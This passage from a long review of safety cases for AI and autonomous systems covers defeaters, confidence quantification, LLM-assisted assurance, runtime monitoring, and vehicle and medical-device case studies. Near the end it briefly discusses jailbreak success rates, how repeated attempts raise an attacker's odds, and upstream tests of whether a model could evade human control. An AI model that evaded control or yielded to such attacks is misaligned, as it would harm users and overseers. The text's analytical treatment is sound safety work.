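Little research has tested whether safety cases work. Leveson knew of few objective studies that compared them with other kinds of regulation. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, reach a similar view in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021). They reject some criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but find the risk of confirmation bias credible. They add that nobody has shown whether most safety activities are effective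 or worth their cost.

Comparisons between countries cannot settle whether safety cases improve safety. According to the article that started the mailing-list discussion, Europe had a third as many chemical accidents as the United States. Leveson replied that Britain's safety record was exceptional at least a century before it had safety cases, and that countries differ in their technology and politics. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* argues that published data, for example from the North Sea, do not support her claims about safety cases. But the North Sea had roughly one inspector for every installation, so its operators might have done well under any rules.

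Evidence from individual projects is mostly anecdotal. Another engineer in the *NYTimes* discussion described a three-year, 50-person rail project in which the safety case helped the team track hazards as colleagues came and went. The rail authority was pleased with it. The benefit is plausible, but the engineer had no similar project without a safety case for comparison.

Safety cases are also hard to review. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an air traffic control safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to almost 400 other documents. Reviewers who must find the argument in so much material may mainly check how it is presented. They also usually know less about the system than its developers do.

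Researchers could feasibly test whether written safety arguments help reviewers find flaws. They could plant ten flaws in a system's records and give the same evidence to two groups of reviewers, one with a written safety argument and one without. If the first group found 65% of the flaws and the second found 50%, about 170 chances to spot a flaw in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. That is 17 reviewers per group, or somewhat more because each reviewer's results would be related. The experiment would not show whether safety arguments prevent accidents.

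Opponents also disagree about what the evidence would have to show. An engineer in *NYTimes* points out that confirmation bias is a natural human failing and affects every kind of regulation. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* objects to using the term for the problem Leveson describes. That problem is that people who write a safety case wrongly conclude "this system is acceptably safe" more often than people who follow prescribed measures. This description captures the disagreement better than "confirmation bias" does, because an assessor with a checklist can also be biased. The evidence would have to show which approach leads to more wrong approvals, and nobody has measured that.

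For learned components, prescriptive rules are a weaker alternative to a safety argument than in Leveson's examples, because there is little settled good practice yet to write into them. A developer who follows a new standard still has to explain why its measures are enough for a particular network.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Supporters have changed the method in response to the criticism. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) sets out a procedure meant to counter confirmation bias, arguments written after the fact, and safety cases that become a paperwork exercise. Under most such proposals, authors would record reasons for doubt as well as reasons for confidence.

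A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Suppose a team claims that its car detects pedestrians reliably and cites a daylight test. A report that the car missed a pedestrian yesterday is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence against the claim. If the team then learns that every person in the test wore bright clothing, that is an undercutting defeater. The claim may still be true, but the test no longer gives much reason to believe it.

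In eliminative argumentation, engineers add such doubts, called defeaters, to the diagram and try to remove them. Viger (2025) explains in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* that confidence grows as engineers resolve each defeater, and that unresolved ones remain visible as residual risks. GSN has a similar "dialectic" extension, in which one claim can challenge another and authors can mark an argument as defeated. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) tells teams to look for counter-evidence and warns that claims still awaiting evidence can become self-fulfilling prophecies.

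The Nimrod's open hazards would have appeared in such a diagram as unanswered challenges, and someone would have had to accept them by name or delay approval. But people who already think the aircraft is safe may write challenges they can easily answer. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* acknowledges that eliminative argumentation cannot guarantee that engineers will find every relevant defeater.

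Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby developed, combines defeaters with stricter rules of inference. Each step should be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the higher claim must be true as well. That usually requires a "side claim" to justify the step. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, list the five kinds of step, called blocks, that the method allows. An invented argument about a pedestrian detector could use all of them:

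| Block | Step in the argument | Side claim | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | "Detects pedestrians reliably" becomes "misses fewer than one in 1,000" | One in 1,000 is good enough for this car | The hazard analysis assumed a lower speed |
| Decomposition | Argue separately for day and night | Day and night cover all operating hours | Nobody tested at dusk |
| Substitution | Replace the detector in the car with its laboratory copy | Both give the same outputs | The car's computer rounds the network's weights |
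| Calculation | 3,000 trials without a miss put the 95% limit at one in 1,000 | The trials are independent | The same 12 actors appear throughout |
| Evidence incorporation | The test report shows no misses | The report counts misses correctly | The labelling software overlooked the same people |

An ordinary safety case might connect the test report directly to the top claim. Side claims let a reviewer see five assumptions and challenge each one. The method cannot make the assumptions true, and a team can still overlook dusk.

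The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, which Chen and colleagues describe as confidence that no credible new information would overturn the judgment. This is more demanding than holding a true belief for a good reason. In Bertrand Russell's example, Alice reads the correct time from a stopped clock, but she would lose her confidence if someone told her the clock had stopped. A safety team can search for such information, but it can never prove that none exists. Chen and colleagues say that Assurance 2.0 still has trouble with measuring confidence, managing leftover doubts and countering confirmation bias.

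### Safety as fallible knowledge

Kaas and Habli (2024) argue in *Assuring AI safety* that a good safety case provides fallible knowledge that a system is safe, and that certainty is the wrong standard. We accept fallible knowledge elsewhere. For example, a doctor can know that a patient has pneumonia without being able to rule out every other explanation.

Kaas and Habli regard a safety claim as descriptive. A hospital might use an AI system to predict when a patient can breathe without a ventilator. Choosing how many wrong predictions to accept is a value judgment, but once someone has set the limit, whether the system stays within it is a question of fact. They concede that facts and value judgments are hard to separate in practice, because people can disagree about whether the same evidence is sufficient.

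Kaas and Habli require a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs, to exclude beliefs that are right only by luck. This requirement makes Leveson's question more important, because if biased teams and overworked reviewers often approve unsafe systems, reading a safety case is not a reliable process, and the reader does not know that the system is safe even when it is. Kaas and Habli explain what kind of confidence a safety case could justify, but showing that safety cases do justify it would require studies of how often approvals turn out to be wrong.

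Kaas and Habli also propose applying the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative communication to safety cases. Grice held that cooperative speakers give enough information but not too much, say what they have grounds to believe, stay relevant and speak clearly. The readers of a safety case may include engineers, doctors and patients, and a 500-page document can contain a sound argument and still fail to inform the people who have to decide.

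### Putting a number on confidence

An assessor may want to know how much confidence an argument justifies, and researchers have proposed ways to calculate it since the 1990s. For example, an argument might claim that the pump's software never turns one keystroke into several, and cite a keypad test report and an independent code review as evidence. The numbers below are invented.

A Bayesian network represents claims and evidence as linked variables with probabilities. Suppose the analyst starts with even odds that the claim is true. Software without the fault would pass the test 98% of the time, and faulty software 20% of the time. The review would find nothing wrong in 90% of sound programs and 30% of faulty ones. If both results are good, and they are independent for a given program, the odds become

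(0.98 / 0.20) × (0.90 / 0.30) = 14.7 to 1,

which is a confidence of 94%.

Dempster–Shafer theory lets the analyst leave some belief uncommitted, where a single probability would hide the difference between ignorance and balanced evidence. Suppose the test report gives 0.8 support to the claim and leaves 0.2 unassigned, and the review gives 0.6 and leaves 0.4. Neither gives any support to the opposite. By Dempster's rule, the combined support is

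1 − (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.92.

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, expresses an opinion as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. One of its rules for combining independent opinions gives, for the same inputs,

(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) / (0.2 + 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.85.

The same evidence therefore gives 92% or 85%, depending on the rule. A larger problem appears if the reviewer never read the code and simply repeated the conclusion of the test report. The review then adds nothing, and only the test should count:

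| Method | Two independent pieces of evidence | Review that only repeats the test |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 94% | 83% |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | 92% | 80% |
| Subjective logic | 85% | 80% |

The analyst has no formula for choosing which column to use. A Bayesian network can represent the dependence, but only if the analyst knows about it and adds a link.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used a weighted average. Only two of the proposals included any empirical assessment. Most of the others offered a single example with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway tried to construct cases where each technique would give an implausible answer, mostly by varying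 the original examples, and succeeded for nine of the 12.

They recommend testing any new technique on extreme inputs. For example, one proposal calculates confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in the specification and confidence in a proof that the software meets it. Suppose both have equal weight, the proof is certainly right and the specification is certainly wrong. The average is 50%, but a perfect proof that software meets the wrong specification, as Warsaw's did, gives no reason to trust the software.

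A technique with a known counterexample might still beat unaided judgment on average, but Graydon and Holloway reply that only controlled experiments or historical studies could establish this. Until such evidence exists, they advise against basing approval of a critical system even partly on the numbers the technique produces. Precise figures may also lead managers to trust a result that nobody would accept if an engineer offered it as an opinion.

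This criticism applies more to the techniques in the NASA study than to conservative Bayesian inference. Those techniques usually turn many judgments about a whole argument into a single figure, which makes a bad judgment harder to find. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few beliefs about one failure rate, and an assessor can challenge each of them.

### Safety arguments written or reviewed by language models

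Large language models can produce a safety argument in minutes, which makes the old worry that such arguments can be mere paperwork more pressing. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, found 14 works on the subject. Seven proposed generating arguments, six proposed generating defeaters and four proposed translating arguments into formal logic; some proposed more than one of these uses. Eight of the 14 described a test of whether their proposal worked.

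Four studies tested the models on notations, which shows little because the answers are in online manuals. Six checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. In one of these, a model fully matched more than half of the known defeaters in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. But the examples were small, and they had been published before the models' training ended, so the training data may have included the answers. Graydon and Lehman concluded that no study had yet shown that the models could handle a full safety argument.

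The evidence is better for using models to suggest doubts, or defeaters. Viger's team had three reviewers assess 171 generated defeaters, mostly to see whether they were specific enough to use. About 52% specified what was wrong, where and why, and only about 5% contained irreparable errors. Eight practitioners then used the tool while developing safety cases and adopted about 32% of its suggestions. Roughly 30% of the defeaters came only from the model and 23% only from people. However, the study had no comparison group and did not show that any defeater prevented an accident.

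Viger argues that a false defeater is fairly harmless because it creates needless doubt, whereas a false argument creates needless confidence. This is mostly right, but needless doubts take up time. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, warns that too many suggestions can distract reviewers from the important ones and replace thinking. He asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to a real project's claims. They found the right general class of problem but missed the specific defeater he considered most important.

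Bloomfield also used the overlap between the two lists to guess how many defeaters existed in total, as biologists estimate the fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some and then fishing again. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ defeaters and share m, the estimate is

n₁ × n₂ / m.

With 40 defeaters listed, this gave an estimated total of about 70. He calls the calculation speculative. It will also tend to give too low an estimate, because two models trained on similar text tend to identify the same defeaters, which makes m too large. A team could then conclude that it had found nearly all the defeaters when both models had missed the same ones.

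Translation into formal logic would let software check an argument for gaps. Bloomfield gave Gemini Pro 285 claims from real safety cases:

| Result of the translation | Claims |
|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 (35%) |
| Small differences, same meaning | 148 (52%) |
| Meaning altered or lost | 36 (13%) |

When one claim was translated into logic, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities". Translating the logic back into English exposed many such losses, but it can miss an error that both translations share. The argument could then pass a formal check even though it no longer makes the original claim.

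Models also disagree when they act as reviewers. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four safety or security cases against four criteria. They used three styles of instruction and ran each combination five times, for a total of 960 reviews. They measured agreement between the models' scores with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative in nine of 12 comparisons.

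In one case, for an infusion pump, two different goals had the label G3. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the goal about overdoses had no evidence. Gemini reported that both goals lacked evidence, although the other had plenty. Yu and colleagues recommend using the models to assist human reviewers. A single team member rated the quality of all 960 reviews, so those ratings also call for some caution.

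Human judgment is an uncertain standard here too. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports that two safety experts agreed only weakly about which generated defeaters were good. It proposes an automatic scoring method that gives more consistent results. But consistent scores can still be wrong, and a scoring method that learns from disputed ratings may repeat one side's mistakes.

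These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer errors. Fewer errors would weaken the objections about invented facts and lost qualifiers, but not the objection about understanding. Bloomfield distinguishes the effort of handling complicated documents, which automation can usefully reduce, from the effort by which engineers come to understand their system. A model that did all the work might produce a better document but leave nobody at the company who understood why the system was safe. Graydon and Lehman add that supervising a model differs from writing an argument, and that researchers need to measure how well people supervise. They suggest comparing the models with a cheaper option, such as a checklist of common defeaters for engineers.

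A more promising arrangement is to decide separately for each piece of work how to check the AI's output. Tan (2026) tried this in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, dividing the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing into 17 units of work. An AI-generated program for the part's geometry passed all 23 fixed checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was precise enough, so the procedure withheld a pass and referred the question to an engineer.

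Geometry suits this approach because software can measure it. Many claims in a safety case, such as "the hazard study found all the significant hazards", have no such check, so a person has to judge them. Tan cites research showing that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that errors are substantially correlated across more than 350 language models. An engineer's signature, or agreement between several models, is therefore weak evidence that an AI-written argument is correct unless someone has examined the hazards independently.

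## Whether the argument stays true after deployment and updates

A safety case that passes a careful review can still become false a year later. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) point out in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* that any safety case written before a system enters service rests on prediction. It covers one version of the system, used by certain people in a certain environment, and all of these can change.

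A safety argument can become false even when the software stays the same, because the environment and the users can change. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* warns that an AI tool's performance can shift with the mix of patients and with each department's scanners and protocols. AuntMinnieEurope's *Ethical AI in radiology* describes a triage tool that radiologists came to depend on faster than anyone had tracked. When the tool went offline, some trainees could no longer report confidently. A safety case that assumed doctors could work without the tool might have been true at deployment but no longer true by the time of the outage.

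Retraining replaces the model that the team tested, so the old test results can't be assumed to apply to the new one. Some safety cases are also false from the start because they omit a hazard that nobody recognizes until the system is in use.

### The dynamic safety case, step by step

A dynamic safety case is one that its owners keep revising as operating data arrive. Denney, Pai and Habli set out the idea in 2015, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026). Its main tool is the safety performance indicator, which compares a measurement with a threshold. Each indicator is tied to a particular claim in the safety case, so engineers know which claim to doubt when a threshold is breached. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as crashes, and leading indicators count earlier signs of trouble, such as low-confidence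 classifications. UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, brought safety performance indicators to self-driving vehicles.

Take the pedestrian detector from the ISO 21448 example, which may lose sight of a person for more than half a second at most once in 10,000 hours. Suppose that 1,000 cars use it for ten hours a day:

1. The engineers record the permitted rate as an assumption, along with the conditions in which they tested it.
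2. They attach an indicator, which is the number of times a week that the detector loses a person it was tracking and finds them again more than half a second later.
3. They monitor the indicator. The fleet drives 70,000 hours a week, so the assumption allows seven losses on average. Because chance will sometimes produce more, they set the threshold at 14.
4. In one October week they count 17 losses, 12 of them in low sun. They reopen the claim that the detector is good enough throughout its operational design domain, and narrow it to exclude low sun.
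5. They make the cars drive more slowly in low sun, retrain the detector and repeat the tests. They restore the original claim only if the new evidence supports it.

A lower threshold detects an increase sooner but raises more false alarms. If the true rate equals the permitted rate, the count will reach 14 by chance in about 1.3% of weeks. If the true rate doubles, the count will reach 14 in only 54% of weeks, so the team may need a second week to notice. A threshold of 11 would catch the doubling in 82% of weeks, but would raise a false alarm about one week in ten.

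The indicator also omits anyone the detector never detects, so the team needs another source for those cases, such as a separate sensor. Other assumptions need their own indicators. For example, the permitted rate was based on a person being in the car's path in one of every 100 losses. If the fleet's data show five in 100, the permitted rate falls to one loss in 50,000 hours, even though the detector has not changed.

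Hawkins and Ryan Conmy choose indicators by looking for ways that events in operation could challenge each claim in the safety argument, then working out what evidence each challenge would produce. The links between claims and evidence are also useful after an update. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework in which a claim reopens when confidence in it falls below a set value, such as 0.95. After a change to the system, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain ones. So far the team has worked out only the design phase in detail, for an imagined robot that inspects a nuclear store.

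Few organisations seem to work this way yet. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people still maintain safety cases largely by hand, at high cost and with frequent errors. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues report in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (2025) that practical applications of dynamic safety cases remain scarce. The method makes sense, but there is little evidence about how well it works.

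### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Crashes and lost pedestrians show up in the data only after something has gone wrong. Out-of-distribution detection aims to give an earlier warning by recognising inputs unlike those the model learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, October 2025) reviews the methods and gives the example of a traffic sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the reader's operational design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have appeared in too few training pictures. Training may also have failed to teach the reader a sign that was in the data.

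The simplest way to detect unfamiliar inputs uses the classifier's own output. A classifier usually gives each possible label a score, and the scores add up to one. If the highest score is low, the input may be unfamiliar. However, networks often give high scores to unfamiliar inputs too. Other methods measure how far the network's internal representation of a new image lies from those of the training images. Another method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, because it tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. Some teams run several models and look for disagreement.

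All of these methods can miss a change in what counts as the right answer. Suppose a hospital adopts a new definition of a cancer grade. The slides look the same as before, but some of the model's answers are now wrong. Hodge and colleagues call this a concept shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct labels do not, as when a car trained on daytime images drives at night.

The review gives few performance figures and no overall accuracy. It cites a comparison of five methods in which the simple highest-score method did best overall, but no method was best on every dataset and model. Another team tested 20 methods, which performed clearly worse when the training labels were unreliable. Many could not distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier had misclassified. CLIP, a model trained on images and text, recognised unfamiliar images that closely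 resembled familiar ones with over 90% accuracy. However, the researchers had given it the names of the unfamiliar classes, which isn't possible for unexpected objects.

A good benchmark score may not mean that a method will work well on the road. The score depends heavily on which unfamiliar images the testers chose, since a cat is easier to tell apart from known traffic signs than a new kind of sign is. Most tests use small or medium-sized datasets. A car has to react within a fixed time, but few papers report how long a method takes to run, and even fewer report the longest time it could take. Large models trained on internet data may also have been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar images.

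Benchmarks may also contain far more unfamiliar images than a real camera captures. Suppose a method flags 90% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones. If ten images in 10,000 are unfamiliar, it will flag nine of them and about 500 familiar images. A car that braked at every alert would be unusable. SMIRK's monitor caused a milder form of this problem when it rejected images of the construction worker.

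Hodge and colleagues also criticise researchers who treat "familiar" as meaning "safe". A robot that learned to avoid collisions under white ceilings should work just as well under black ones, but a detector can still miss a pedestrian in a familiar scene. The share of unfamiliar images is a useful leading indicator because engineers can investigate when it rises, but it is much weaker evidence that the remaining images are safe.

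### Updating confidence during operation

Herd and Heinemann connect indicators to a running estimate of confidence. They use subjective logic, which can calculate an opinion about a claim from counts. After r successes and s failures, its three parts are

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Their test system was a neural network that detects traffic cones for a function meant to recognise highway construction sites. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These results give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001 in the claim that the network performs well enough. The team then manually added more uncertainty because even a large test set may be poor.

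During operation, a monitor examines ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a failure if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. If eight frames pass and two fail, the belief that the indicator is holding is 8/12, the disbelief is 2/12 and the uncertainty is 2/12.

Simply adding these counts to the original results would only lower belief from 0.956 to 0.955. The method therefore adds a penalty for failures, which immediately moves some belief to disbelief. If the penalty is the proportion 2/12, belief drops to about 0.80. Windows without failures add no penalty, and confidence recovers slowly as they accumulate.

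The team ran the method in a driving simulator. In one scene the network missed several cones, probably because some cones hid others. Belief in the claim fell sharply and then partly recovered, with less uncertainty at the end than at the start. Belief rose during a drive without failures. After a short drive at night, considerable uncertainty remained because the monitor had collected little evidence.

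These results show that the calculation behaves as its designers intended, but not that a belief of 0.80 corresponds to any particular level of danger. The designers gave up the usual rules of probability to get a faster response, so the number works better as an alarm than as an estimate of risk. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent, but a hidden cone will often stay hidden from one second to the next. The largest obstacle to using it on the road is that the monitor relied on the simulator for the position of every cone. A real car has no record of the cones it missed, so someone would have to label recordings afterwards or compare the camera with another sensor.

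### What hospital use revealed about a prostate cancer system

Paige Prostate Suite examines digital slides of prostate tissue, marks areas that may contain cancer and grades the cancer it finds. The pathologist makes the diagnosis. In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) studied the suite's introduction at one of three National Health Service sites in Britain. They mapped how samples and data moved through the hospital, applied guidewords to each step, and compared the hazards they found with those the developer had recorded.

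They identified eight hazards. Four were more precise versions of a single broad entry in the developer's records, "false quantification and/or grading for cancer". Three of these concern a coloured map of suspicious tissue, which may mark too little, too much or the wrong area. The fourth, a cancer grade that differs from the pathologist's, arose because the hospital used the detection and grading tools together. The comparison by Jia and colleagues suggests that the developer had foreseen the general danger but not the forms it would take in this hospital. Paterson and colleagues make a stronger claim, that nobody had identified such hazards during design.

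The hospital also added a risk by requiring staff to remove patients' identities from slides before the AI system received them, because a result could then return to the wrong patient. A unique link for each patient now guards against this. The team judged that the new safeguard roughly offset the new risk.

Some of the hazards occurred with real patients. In one case, the system correctly reported cancer on a slide but highlighted a harmless spot instead of the cancer, which was 0.6 millimetres long. In an earlier study, a pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to "benign" after the system also highlighted a harmless spot. That version lacked the map of suspicious tissue, which now makes the mistake less likely, so the team rated the hazard's severity as negligible. They add that the rating would have to change if pathologists gradually stopped searching the rest of the slide.

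The team also rated a late result as negligible, because pathologists can report without the AI. That assumption is worth tracking with an indicator, given the trainees who struggled when their triage tool disappeared. For instance, pathologists could regularly report some cases unaided. A later evaluation at all three sites concluded that hospitals can use the system safely and effectively in routine diagnosis, according to Pathology in Practice's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis*.

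### Failed assumptions at Cruise and Waymo

Neither Cruise nor Waymo has published its full safety case, so the assumptions in this table are inferences from what the cars did.

| Company and date | What the cars did | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | Pulled over with a pedestrian underneath | Leaving the traffic lane after a collision reduces the risk |
| Waymo, 2025 and January 2026 | Stopped for school buses, then drove on too early | A car that gives way will wait until the bus has finished |
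| Waymo, December 2025 | Halted in traffic during power cuts | Stopping is safe, however many cars do it at once |
| Waymo, April 2026 | Slowed for a flooded road and drove in | Slowing is enough when the water may be too deep |
| Waymo, June and November 2026 | Entered closed ramps and lanes on freeways | The car will recognise a temporary closure |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | The car will obey a person directing traffic |

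Another vehicle threw the pedestrian into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. Its software then classified the event as a side collision and moved the car out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. The rule may have seemed safe because pulling over is sensible after most collisions. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to collisions.

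The school bus case shows how hard it is to know whether a repair has worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo's cars could move off while a bus's red lights were still flashing. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company updated the software on 17 November 2025 and believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month after the update. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining others from January 2026, after the formal recall. Waymo's comparison may still be correct, because a fleet can do better than the average driver and still break the law repeatedly.

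In the flood, the problem was how the car responded to water, so a test of whether it could detect water would have missed the fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be too deep to cross. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an empty car drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio and was swept away. While engineers worked on a permanent repair, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). In safety case terms, Waymo narrowed the operating context until it could support the original claim again.

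Waymo issued recalls over freeway closures twice in 2026. In June it recalled almost 4,000 cars after several had entered closed freeway zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had driven past ramp closure signs. In November the company issued two more recalls, for closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, which covered all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Days before those recalls, California had barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

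Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem, so its injury rate, which is far below that of human drivers, would not have revealed the problem. A leading indicator could have, such as a count of entries into closed lanes with a threshold of one. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* describes gridlock during San Francisco's power cuts, which a record of individual crashes would also omit.

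### How regulators handle updates

Medical regulators traditionally expect a company to seek new approval for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This discourages companies from retraining a model, even to correct a known weakness. The US Food and Drug Administration therefore allows a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the original device. Under its guidance, first finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The company then needs no further submission to release a change that follows the plan.

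Suppose a company wants its cancer detector to work with a new slide scanner. Its plan might allow it to retrain the detector on images from that scanner, and to release the new model only if it finds at least 97% of cancers in a fresh test set and does no worse on images from the old scanners. Extending the detector to a different type of cancer would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

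The plan sets the standard of evidence before the company has an updated model it is eager to release. But it covers only the changes and measurements that somebody foresaw. It also has to specify what the company compares each new model with. If the plan allows each update to find half a percentage point fewer cancers than the previous version, five updates could lose 2.5 points without breaking the rule. Comparing each version with the original would prevent this.

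The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, but it does not count changes that the provider described in the first assessment as substantial modifications. Under the UN's system of vehicle approval, a manufacturer must check whether a software update affects what the authority approved and, if it does, return to the authority before releasing the update. The new UN rules for driverless cars also require monitoring and reporting once the cars are in service.

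US federal law does not require advance approval of vehicle software. Companies release updates when they choose, and file a recall if the earlier version had a safety defect. When Waymo filed its school bus recall in December 2025, its cars already had the new software. A company can therefore repair a dangerous fault within days, but it can introduce a new one just as quickly, and no outsider has to examine the evidence first. For routine retraining of learned components, a plan agreed in advance seems better, provided the company can still restrict its cars immediately in an emergency.

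### Why systems rarely learn during operation

Developers of safety-critical systems usually prevent the systems from adjusting their own parameters during operation. Paige's algorithm, for example, is fixed once the company releases it. AMLAS mainly covers models that finish training before use, and the first version of the aviation standard will exclude models that keep learning.

Every new version needs its own evidence. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and all receive the same newly trained model every night. Each version then drives only 10,000 hours. Even if there are no failures that day, the 3/n bound limits the failure rate only to about one in 3,300 hours. If each car learns separately, each version has ten hours of evidence and the limit is about one failure in three hours. When a system changes itself, there is also no time to show that the new version is no worse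 than the old one, so evidence about earlier versions is of little use.

Learning can also make monitors miss changes they should detect. If a camera lens slowly clouds over, a fixed monitor will eventually report that the images no longer resemble the training data. A monitor that updates every night on the latest images will come to treat the cloudy view as normal and may never raise an alert. Hodge and colleagues describe a related problem, in which continuous learning changes the detector's specification after deployment and so widens the semantic gap.

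Developers can get much of the benefit of learning during operation by separating learning from use. Cars record difficult situations, engineers retrain the model on them elsewhere, and a few cars try the new version once it has passed its tests. This is slower than learning on the road, which could matter if conditions change suddenly. It is easiest to show that learning during operation is safe when a guard that doesn't learn can keep the system safe whatever the model does. The safety case can then rest on the guard, and its owners mainly need to monitor whether the guard's assumptions still hold.

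## Whether safety cases carry over to general-purpose models

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that conventional safety cases do not fit general-purpose models, which developers train for many tasks rather than one defined use. One reason they give is that the owner of a large language model can change it without notice. A company that builds a product on that model may therefore be unable to freeze it and write a safety case for that version, as the developer of a cancer detector can. Developers also do not specify a general-purpose model's abilities in advance. They train it on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. Many of its tasks lack an agreed right answer, so evaluators compare the model with whatever people used before. They can then claim only that it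 is no worse than the old system, which may never have been shown to be safe.

### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues call conventional safety work "downstream" because it assesses a system in the setting where people use it. "Upstream" work assesses the capabilities of the model itself, often before anyone knows which products will contain it. Upstream assessors ask, for example, whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it could evade human control.

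Upstream test results are hard to relate to downstream safety targets. Jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into a harmful answer, have succeeded in tens of per cent of tests, while downstream targets may be one failure in a million operations or fewer. McDermid and colleagues point out that the importance of this gap depends on the context, which upstream frameworks largely leave out. Suppose a jailbreak works 20% of the time. On a ship where only the crew can instruct the model, and the crew want to arrive safely, this may hardly matter. On a public website, an attacker can keep looking for failures, so a low failure rate on ordinary requests gives little protection. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

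Carmakers already have a way to analyse a part before they know which vehicle it will go into, which ISO 26262 calls a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues have found this kind of analysis difficult even for an electric motor. A carmaker might fit a motor to every wheel, use motors only at the rear, or combine one rear motor with one for each front wheel. Engineers have to analyse every arrangement, which is more complicated than analysing one actual design.

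In a hazard study, analysts apply guidewords such as "too much" to a component's output. This works for a motor because it has few uses and always produces torque, and too much torque at one wheel pulls a car sideways. A language model's output might be a recipe, a drug dose or a ship's route, so analysts cannot tell whether "too much" text is a hazard until they know what people will do with it.

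McDermid and colleagues suggest that model developers describe the general ways their models fail, such as performing badly when conditions differ from training, and that product engineers work out what each failure would mean for their product. For a car moved from France to Germany, the engineers would ask whether the road signs differ and whether shared signs are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them. Nobody has yet worked out this method in detail.

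### A driving system that takes instructions

Conventional practice carries over most easily when a general-purpose model is part of a product with a defined use. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a partial safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that drives in the CARLA simulator. It takes in images and text and produces both driving actions and explanations in words.

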